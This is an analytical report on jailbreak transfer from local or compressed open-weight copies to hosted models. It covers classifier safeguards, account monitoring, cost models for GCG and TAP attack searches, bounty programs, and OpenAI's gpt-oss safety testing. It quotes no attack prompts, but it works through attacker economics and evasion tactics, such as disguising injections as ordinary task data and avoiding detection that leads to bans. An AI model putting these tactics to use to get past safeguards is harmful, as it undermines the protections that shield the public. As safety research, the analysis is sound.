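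Sampling settings affect how much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt. Six of the 36 endpoints that Mei and colleagues probed ignored the requested temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. If an endpoint always picks the highest-scoring token, repeated attempts give nearly identical replies, so a prompt that succeeds on one local attempt in ten would work on that endpoint almost every time or almost never.

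Providers may also apply penalties that discourage the model from repeating itself. In earlier tests by Mei and colleagues, the developer's own endpoint appeared to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, which typically means subtracting 1.5 from the score of every token already in the reply. Du and colleagues report that a token's score typically shifts by about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16, so the penalty is more than fifty times larger. But the penalty can't affect the first token of a reply, and the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses.

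Finally, a provider may set a lower limit on reply length than the local program does. A jailbreak whose harmful content comes late in the reply would then count as a success locally and a failure on the service. A judge that scores only the opening sentence would miss this difference.

### Classifiers around a closed model

An open-weight model's only protection against jailbreaks is its training, unless the provider adds safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card warns that companies using the model may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted models. The best-measured safeguards of this kind are Anthropic's classifiers.

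In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an input classifier that reads the user's prompt and an output classifier that scores the reply after each new token and can stop it partway through. They trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks that asked about chemical weapons, including types of attack left out of the classifiers' training. It reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. With the classifiers, the system refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic says is not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

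Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested a stricter prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a domain. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

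A sample of the participants' prompts shows how much each layer contributed:

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The model's own refusals stopped few of these prompts, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. But people had written the prompts to get past classifiers, often by softening the question until it was barely harmful. This softening explains why the success rate was low even on a model without safety training.

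The successful submissions did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models. A search on a local copy with no classifier selects prompts only for making the model comply, so it does not favor prompts that a classifier would miss.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version of the system that needs less compute. A linear probe on the protected model's activations screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. The table compares four designs. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

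| Design | Added compute (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

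The final design needs far less compute than the earlier one. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%, which roughly matches 3.5% of the earlier 23.7%. The refusal rate is also lower, at 0.05% compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They report a larger improvement because they compare the 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the test questions changed partway through. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a jailbreak for the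 final design that got comparably detailed answers to all eight questions.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the model itself could block a jailbreak asking for a fraudulent email or bad financial advice, unless the provider also filters those topics. Many of the requests that *JailBound* sent to Claude and GPT were of this milder kind.

### Rerouting, monitoring and account bans

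By late 2026, the largest developers had extended such filters to other subjects. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes as configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organizations must apply for access through verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

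In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. It blocks some harmless requests so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.05% of queries in Cunningham and colleagues' test, but a session can contain many queries and the newer safeguards cover more subjects.

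OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and says that OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions as a result.

When Fable's safeguards block a request, another model may answer it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and Anthropic later named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. This makes transfer harder to measure. A researcher who sends a jailbreak to Fable and gets a harmful reply may have jailbroken the fallback model, and a harmless reply may show only that the classifier worked. The researcher would have to record which model answered.

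Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring among its safeguards. Offline monitoring examines use after the fact, so it can catch attacks that the live filters missed, but it requires the provider to keep records. Fable users have to accept that Anthropic retains their data for 30 days, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A provider that finds repeated jailbreak attempts in its records can close the account, although none of the classifier experiments measured how much bans reduce successful attacks.

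Providers can also use records and reports to repair a hosted system after release. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The attacker's local copy would not have changed. Unlike a rate measured between two downloaded files, a transfer rate measured on a hosted system therefore goes out of date as the provider changes the system.

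### How many local successes get through

Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on a local copy. If 60 of them get past the hosted model's own refusals, and filters stop 95% of those 60, three remain:

0.60 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.03

The 95% is realistic for the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers cover. In the chemical-weapons test, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of what the model let through. In the sample of participants' prompts, they reduced it from 14% to 0.5%, stopping about 96%. The 60% is only an illustration. A success rate measured on a hosted service, such as *JailBound*'s 32.9% for GPT-5.1, can't replace it, because that rate already includes the effect of any filters on the service and multiplying it by 5% would count them twice.

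The calculation also assumes that the filters stop the same share of transferred jailbreaks as they did of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests. That would hold if a prompt's chance of getting past the filters didn't depend on whether it got past the model's refusals, but the two are probably related. A prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to mislead the model may mislead a classifier too. If the filters stopped only 80% of such prompts, 12 of the 100 would get through. The filters might stop a larger share of prompts that use a meaningless suffix, because the suffix weakens the model's refusal without hiding what the request or the reply is about. If they stopped 99.5% of those, the expected number getting through would be 0.3.

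Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of such dependence between filters. Scores on jailbreak attempts were more similar between two classifiers built from separate language models than between the probe and one of those classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced attack success more than combining the two classifiers did. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks independently, 1% get through, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% do. These results cover only filters, so they don't establish how much the attacks a filter misses overlap with those that get past the model's own refusals.

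Even a 3% success rate matters if an attacker has hundreds of local successes to try. But the provider can see the failures. In the example, the filters block 57 prompts for every three that succeed. If the provider closed an account after its fifth blocked prompt, the attacker would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one jailbreak through first (1 − 0.95^5). The attacker could raise that chance by opening new accounts, which the provider could make harder by requiring verified identities.

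### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak that gets through may still produce a poor answer. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by making models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbreaking them. Using harmless questions with known answers meant that the researchers could check whether the jailbroken replies were right. They defined the tax as the share of normal accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

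tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

They tested eight jailbreaks, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The size of the loss varied widely between attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues have since measured the loss of accuracy on a much stronger model. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, with and without two jailbreaks designed to evade the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Guessing would score 25%, so the more damaging jailbreak left the model only about 7 points better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

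A jailbreak found on a local copy may reduce the model's accuracy less than one designed to evade a filter, since the local search doesn't need to disguise anything. But an undisguised prompt is also easier for a filter to stop. An attacker who adapts it to get through may lose much of the accuracy that made the hosted model worth attacking.

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, a free model that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, answers 71.5% of GPQA Diamond correctly at its highest reasoning setting without tools. Opus 4 scored lower than that under either jailbreak. The comparison favors the local model, because it might also need a jailbreak to answer harmful questions, which would reduce its accuracy too. The strongest hosted models of late 2026 are also well ahead of Opus 4, and could lose a third of their accuracy and still be more useful to an attacker than any model that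 fits on a desktop computer.

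## What local prototyping costs and saves

An attacker who wants a jailbreak for a hosted model can search on that model directly, or search on a local copy and try only the prompts that work there on the hosted model. Local attempts are cheaper, but the attacker also spends money finding the many prompts that then fail on the hosted model. Companies that test their own models face a similar choice, but they need to find most of the jailbreaks, while an attacker may need only one.

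### A cost model

Suppose a local search costs $10 per run and succeeds on one run in five. A local success then costs $50 on average, because the attacker also pays for the four failures. If checking each one on the hosted model costs another $2 and a quarter of them transfer, the attacker has to find and check four for every one that works, at a total of $208. In general:

cost per hosted success = (cost of a local run / local success rate + cost of checking) / conditional transfer rate

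A search on the hosted model has no transfer step:

cost per hosted success = cost of a direct run / success rate of direct runs

The local route is cheaper when the transfer rate exceeds the cost of a checked local success divided by the cost of a direct success. In this example, a checked local success costs $52. If a direct success costs $400, the local route is cheaper when more than 13% of local successes transfer (52 / 400).

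### Local GCG and direct TAP

Hofer and colleagues give run times and success rates for searching on a local model and for attacking a hosted model directly, although they planted instructions for AI agents (prompt injections) rather than jailbreaking chatbots. A GCG search on Qwen3-4B took about 1.5 hours on an NVIDIA H200 data-center GPU, and the resulting injections worked on 23% of attempts. They also ran TAP directly against GPT-5, with GPT-5 drafting the injections and GPT-5-mini scoring the replies. A TAP run took about 0.6 hours on average, and the injections worked on 4.5% of attempts.

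The table uses two of the transfer rates given earlier, about 25% for the larger Qwen models and an upper limit of 2% for GPT-5. It leaves out the cost of checking.

| Route | Hours per run | Success rate of runs | Transfer rate | Hours per hosted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local GCG, larger Qwen as target | 1.5 | 23% | 25% | 26 |
| Local GCG, GPT-5 as target | 1.5 | 23% | 2% | 326 |
| Direct TAP on GPT-5 | 0.6 | 4.5% | – | 13, plus API fees |

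For local GCG to match direct TAP in hours, about half of its local successes would have to work on GPT-5.

These figures are only rough. The 23% covers all 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, while the transfer rates cover 20 combinations where a search had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The 0.6 hours is an average across TAP runs, and runs against GPT-5 may have taken longer. The main experiment by Hofer and colleagues avoids mixing the two sets of combinations. When they sent GPT-5 the GCG injections from open-weight models, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. At 1.5 hours per search, each success against GPT-5 therefore took at least 150 hours, more than ten times as long as with direct TAP.

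On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked on 44.6% of attempts, so a local success took about 1.3 hours, compared with 6.5 for GCG. At that rate, searching locally would save time if just over 10% of the injections also worked on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues measured transfer only for GCG, so it is unknown whether TAP's injections transfer that often.

Even the local TAP runs depended on a hosted service, because GPT-5 wrote the injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate fell to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B and 2.8% on GPT-5, which raises the time needed to attack GPT-5 directly to about 21 hours. An attacker who wants to keep the whole search private needs an open-weight model that writes injections well and runs on the same hardware as the model under attack.

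### Prices in late 2026

Renting an H200 cost roughly $2 to $11 an hour in the second half of 2026. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives a standard price of $4.59 and a spot price of $2.29, and lists the largest cloud companies at about $10.00–10.60. In July, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) listed its own price as $3.49 and CoreWeave's, a larger competitor, as about $6.31. Both Jarvislabs and Hyperbolic rent out GPUs, so their comparisons are also advertising.

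| Local GCG | GPU-hours | At $2.29 | At $4.59 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local success | 6.5 | $15 | $30 | $65 |
| One hosted success at 25% transfer | 26 | $60 | $120 | $261 |
| One hosted success at 2% transfer | 326 | $747 | $1,497 | $3,261 |

These prices can change quickly. One-year contracts for the H100, the previous model, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

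Hofer and colleagues don't report what they paid for API calls, but GPU prices can be used to estimate when running TAP directly on the hosted model would be cheaper than prototyping locally. At a 4.5% success rate, direct TAP takes about 22 runs per success. If jailbreaks transferred from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 as often as they do to the larger Qwen models, the local route would cost $120 per success at the standard price, and direct TAP would be cheaper if each run cost less than about $5.40. At 2% transfer, direct TAP would be cheaper below about $67 per run.

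With the settings Hofer and colleagues used, a run tests at most 105 candidate injections, so $5.40 allows about 5 cents for each. That has to pay for at least one call each to the model that writes the injection, the target and the judge. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 5 cents buys 5,000 tokens, which models that reason at length could easily use up. The two routes might therefore cost about the same at 25% transfer, but at 2% the direct route is clearly cheaper unless the fees are far higher than this.

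GPT-5 is several releases old, and OpenAI's newer models are harder to attack. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810 ready-made injections from public competitions, with an estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks on these models have presumably become more expensive, and transferred ones probably have too, but the published figures don't show which cost has risen more.

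### What an attacker gains from the weights

People usually run GCG locally to get gradients, but in the agent experiment, choosing tokens at random worked about as well. Over four searches per combination, the random version succeeded at least once for about 67% of combinations and standard GCG for about 50%. Both versions tested 256 candidates at each of 800 steps and kept the one that made an agreeing reply most likely.

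Random search did far worse than GCG when Wang and colleagues tested PrecisionDiff. But they describe their random search as undirected, so it may not have kept the best candidate at each step. They were also searching for prompts on which two precisions disagree, which are harder to find by chance than ordinary jailbreaks.

A token search needs the probability of a chosen reply even if it doesn't use gradients, and hosted chatbots normally don't return that probability. TAP needs only the reply's text, so the only reasons to run it on a local copy are price and privacy. On the same small model, TAP's injections worked nearly twice as often as GCG's.

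### What compression saves in hardware

Compression saves less on a gradient search than one would expect from the file sizes. Agnihotri and colleagues ran GCG on a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, but their software couldn't compute gradients through the 4-bit arithmetic. They restored the rounded weights to 16-bit format for the search, which gave up the memory saving, and then tested the suffix on the actual 4-bit copy. Finding one suffix took 3 hours on four 40 GB A100 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. The search also had to keep the original model in memory, because the suffix was meant to fail on that model.

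The weights often take up only a small part of the total memory. Qwen3-4B needs about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, while the H200 in the agent experiment has 144 gigabytes. Much of the remaining memory presumably went to processing many candidates at once, each with the agent's instructions and tool descriptions attached. Weight-only compression also doesn't necessarily make the search faster, because the computer still has to decompress the weights and do the same multiplications.

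The saving matters more for larger models and for attacks without gradients. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, nearly all of an H200's memory, but only about 35 at 4 bits. Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for the electricity each attempt uses, so the constraint is time. If 2% of jailbreaks transfer, the 326 hours needed for one success on the hosted model is about two weeks of continuous work on an H200, and would be over four months on a computer a tenth as fast.

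Wang and colleagues timed GCG on an A40, an older data-center GPU, at 5.31 seconds per step for a 7-billion-parameter model. Successful searches on Vicuna-7B took an average of 59 steps, so they estimate about 313 seconds per successful search. But half of the searches ran for all 200 steps, or about 18 minutes, without finding anything. Including that time, each success took about 23 minutes on average (313 + 1,062 seconds).

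PrecisionDiff runs two copies of the model on two GPUs and takes 9.97 seconds per step. Wang and colleagues report that its successful searches take about 449 seconds, longer than GCG's. But it fails less often than GCG, so it needs only about 20 minutes per success with failed searches included, or about 41 minutes of GPU time across the two GPUs.

### Secrecy, retries and reuse

The hourly figures don't account for how much of the attack the provider can see. At 22 runs per success and up to 105 candidates per run, an attacker using TAP directly could send GPT-5 as many as 2,300 injections per success. With local GCG, the attacker sends about 50 prompts per success if 2% transfer, and about 4 if 25% do. If the provider closes accounts after repeated attempts, both formulas should include the cost of new accounts, which adds far more to the direct route. An attacker who would lose a verified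 account after a few dozen failures might reasonably prefer 326 GPU-hours of local search to 13 hours of direct search.

Free retries let a local attacker discard prompts that worked only by chance, but their benefit is limited because extra search can also overfit the prompts to the local model, as in Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

Reusing a prompt can change the cost more than anything else. If a single prompt works for many requests, the attacker divides the search cost among them:

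cost per hosted success = (cost of a local success / number of requests + cost of checking) / transfer rate

A universal GCG search took 21.9 hours, which costs about $100 at Jarvislabs' standard price. The transfer rate is the share of tasks on which the resulting prompt works against a hosted model. At 7.7%, the rate for attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt would work on about six of 80 tasks, or under 4 hours of search time per success. At the GPT-5 rate of under 2%, it would work on fewer than two.

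Direct attacks benefit from reuse too, and in this experiment they benefited more. Four universal TAP runs against GPT-5 took about 10 hours in total (about 2.4 hours each) and produced injections that worked at least once on 24 of the 80 combinations, or 30%. The single-task version, which searches separately for each combination, worked on only about 14%. However, the universal injections never worked on GPT-5 in the travel-booking tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the search.

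The strongest argument for attacking the real target directly is that the attacker gets feedback from it. On Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded with the first or second injection it tried, usually one of the authority-style commands that GPT-5 mostly ignored. A search that stops there won't try subtler injections. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like an ordinary part of the user's task, such as payment details in a bill. An attacker who searches on an easy local model needs few attempts per success but may collect the kind of prompts that the target ignores.

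That feedback depends on the judge's accuracy. When the judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted that an injection would succeed, it was right 29.4% of the time against GPT-5 and 52.3% of the time against Qwen3-4B. It missed no successes on either model, but its false positives can end a search too early or steer it toward prompts that don't work. Hofer and colleagues suggest that better judges would make TAP more effective, which would further lower the cost of the direct route.

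### Screening on a compressed copy

Developers don't need a local copy to get around a provider's controls, because they own the model and can test it in any format. They may still want to save computing time by running a large set of prompts on a compressed copy and testing only the successes on the deployed version. This makes each jailbreak cheaper to find if

cost of a test on the copy / cost of a test on the deployed version < share of jailbreaks the copy catches − share of prompts it passes on

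Kaya's counts for 16-bit models and their 4-bit copies, given earlier, show how this works for ready-made jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Prompts passed on | Jailbreaks of the 16-bit model caught | Highest cost ratio at which screening pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 400 test prompts | 35% | 70% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 development prompts | 54% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 development prompts | 34% | 91% | 0.58 |

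If a test on the compressed copy costs a quarter as much as one on the 16-bit model, screening prompts on the copy first lowers the cost per jailbreak by about 15% for Llama and about 36% for Qwen3-4B. Screening misses 54 of the 180 jailbreaks for Llama, but only 4 of 47 for Qwen3-4B. A developer can't know which case applies without testing some prompts on both versions.

A cost ratio of one quarter may also be optimistic. Judging a reply costs the same whether or not the model under test is compressed. If the judge is a large hosted model, it could account for most of the bill, and compressing a small model under test would save almost nothing.

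Screening makes most sense when successes are rare and the deployed system is expensive to run. If 2% of prompts work on the copy and these include 80% of the jailbreaks that work on the deployed system, screening lowers the cost per jailbreak found as long as a test on the copy costs less than 0.78 times as much as a test on the deployed system. Screening makes little sense for a model that the developer will serve in a compressed format anyway, because the tests can run on the deployed version from the start.

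Rounding causes only some of the errors. A bare local copy also lacks the hosted service's system prompt and filters, so the service would block many prompts that work on the copy. These false alarms cost money to check but do no other harm. Missed jailbreaks are more serious because the developer never sees them. Agnihotri and colleagues' suffix would cause false alarms, because it slightly raised compliance on the 4-bit copy and lowered it on the original. Local testing would miss a suffix with the opposite effect.

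### How many prompts to check

A small sample can show whether a particular copy is a good screen. The number of prompts needed to estimate a rate p within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The required number of prompts is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 prompts. A margin of 5 points requires about 384.

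Testing 96 local successes on the deployed version estimates the conditional transfer rate, but not how many jailbreaks the local screen missed. To estimate that, a tester should also try 96 randomly chosen prompts that failed on the local copy. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 prompts failed locally, and 19 of the 96 sampled failures work on the deployed version. The screen then missed about 1,400 jailbreaks, give or take 560. If none of the 96 works, up to about 3% of the local failures, or 210 prompts, could still work on the deployed version.

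The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Ninety-six requests with the same suffix attached show how well that suffix transfers, but they are close to a single observation about suffixes in general. A better sample would spread the prompts over many requests and several attack methods, and give each prompt the same number of attempts on both versions of the model.

Testing transfer costs very little with ready-made prompts, but optimized prompts require local searches that cost far more than the hosted tests. At Hofer and colleagues' rates, getting 96 local successes with GCG would take about 626 GPU-hours, or about $2,900 at $4.59 an hour. This expense may help explain why so many published transfer rates come from a few dozen requests or a handful of suffixes.

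Old jailbreaks take the least work to test because someone has already found them, and retesting them can show that a developer has kept old weaknesses closed. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* describes how this bounty program tries everything in its catalog on each new model. The program had recorded 11 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Fable 5 before a publicized one led to the model's temporary withdrawal. OpenAI likewise retested known jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions, but its searches for new methods found more jailbreaks, so retesting a catalog can't replace those searches.

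### The price of testing directly

Expert testing times give another estimate of the effort needed to attack a hosted system directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two systems released six months apart, in which testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

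Other subjects are much less protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies contrasts the 5 hours it took to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Even strong cybersecurity safeguards have lasted only hours. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

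A skilled attacker has little to gain from a local copy. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find on the hosted system, working locally saves almost nothing. If it takes 7 hours, much of that time probably goes on getting past classifiers that the local copy doesn't have. At an assumed $200 an hour, 7 hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, slightly less than the estimated $1,500 for one GCG injection that transfers at 2%, and the expert's jailbreak works on many requests. Local search makes more sense for people who lack that skill but have computing time to spare.

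Companies pay far more for a jailbreak than the time spent finding it costs. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

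A bounty overstates the cost of the successful search because it also pays for disclosure and has to attract people who may earn nothing. At Jarvislabs' standard price, $50,000 would rent an H200 for about 10,900 hours. At 326 hours each, that is enough for about 33 transferred injections, though not necessarily universal ones.

Developers run automated tests on a much larger scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which would cost over $700,000 even at an assumed $1 an hour. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports about 200,000 hours for one part of the work, counting only the model under test, not the models that wrote the attacks. OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of compute, so the smaller figure needn't mean weaker testing.

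Expert testers are still needed even with large-scale automated search. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours.

OpenAI's testers also had information that a local copy can't provide. OpenAI's own red team could read Astra's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards. Four outside firms could see which stage of the protection had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbroken model to break the policy and remain capable.

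Researchers without such an arrangement can still test hosted models on a large scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on both hosted models, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. A local copy is most useful to outside testers for debugging their tools and discarding weak prompts before they spend money or use up account access on the hosted model.

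## The gpt-oss release and decisions to publish weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI also runs closed models that it trained in similar ways, so the release raised the question of whether publishing one model's weights makes a developer's other models easier to jailbreak. OpenAI tested gpt-oss extensively before releasing it, but its published jailbreak results don't show whether it does.

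It would be unsurprising if some jailbreaks transferred from gpt-oss to OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, so those models would split most adversarial suffixes into the same tokens as gpt-oss. These similarities don't guarantee transfer, however. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a developer and tokenizer, yet GCG suffixes from the smaller model almost never worked on the larger one in Lin and colleagues' tests.

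### What OpenAI tested before the release

For its jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had a grading model check the replies against company policy. The table converts the published scores into the percentage of unsafe replies. OpenAI offered o4-mini only as a hosted model.

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
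| Violence | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sexual content | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

OpenAI concludes that the gpt-oss models generally perform similarly to o4-mini against ready-made jailbreaks. Its test doesn't measure how well gpt-oss withstands a search method such as GCG, which someone with the weights can use to find new ones.

All three models did much worse on a harder set of long conversations meant to resemble real use. On non-violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe replies 30.8% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 34.4% and o4-mini 34.2%. With failure rates this high, any test of whether jailbreaks transfer to o4-mini would need plain requests as a baseline.

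The gpt-oss models followed system messages less reliably than o4-mini. In one test, the system message forbade a certain reply and a user message tried to elicit it. o4-mini withheld the reply 91.7% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0% and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%. OpenAI warns that a company running gpt-oss may therefore find it harder to block a jailbreak with a system message. So a jailbreak that works on gpt-oss by overriding the system message may well fail on o4-mini.

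OpenAI also studied the different threat of people retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models scored below o3 overall, and o3 itself was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in those fields. On outside biology tests, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model.

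Other leading developers of open-weight models had published less about safety testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which appeared a month before the gpt-oss release, notes that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 and that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's retraining method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. It declined a proposal to estimate how much an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and filling in the answers it refused to give with another model. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in these tests, so the result would reveal little about real attacks. The proposal did not address whether a jailbreak found on one model would work on the other.

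Wallace and colleagues' biology tests also couldn't measure whether publishing gpt-oss would make o3 more dangerous through transferred jailbreaks. The tests compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3, so the comparison already assumed that attackers could get past all of o3's refusals.

### Why similar scores don't show shared jailbreaks

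If two models receive the same 100 jailbreak prompts and each fails on 10, their scores are identical, but the transfer rate between them could be anything from zero to 100%.

| Which prompts work | Prompts that work on both models | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 on each model | 10 | 100% |
| An overlap expected by chance | 1 | 10% |
| A different 10 on each model | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI's scores are consistent with almost as wide a range of transfer rates. On requests about non-violent crime, 4.0% of replies from gpt-oss-20b were unsafe, compared with 2.0% from o4-mini. If both models received the same prompts, at most half of the prompts that worked on gpt-oss-20b could also have worked on o4-mini, and possibly none did. For gpt-oss-120b, the upper limit is 95% for non-violent crime and 53% for violence.

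OpenAI could probably calculate the real overlap for these ready-made jailbreaks by counting the prompts that worked on both models.

### Which risks depend on transfer

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can misuse the released model, attack hosted products that other companies build on it, or use it to prepare attacks on the developer's closed models. Evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer matters for both kinds of attack, but hardly at all for misuse of the released model.

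Someone who wants harmful help from gpt-oss hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away or download a copy that someone else has retrained. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. At late-2026 prices, $200 would pay for only six or seven successful GCG searches on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, whereas retraining removes refusals for nearly every request.

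Attackers already use open models directly, which doesn't require jailbreaks to transfer to hosted models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

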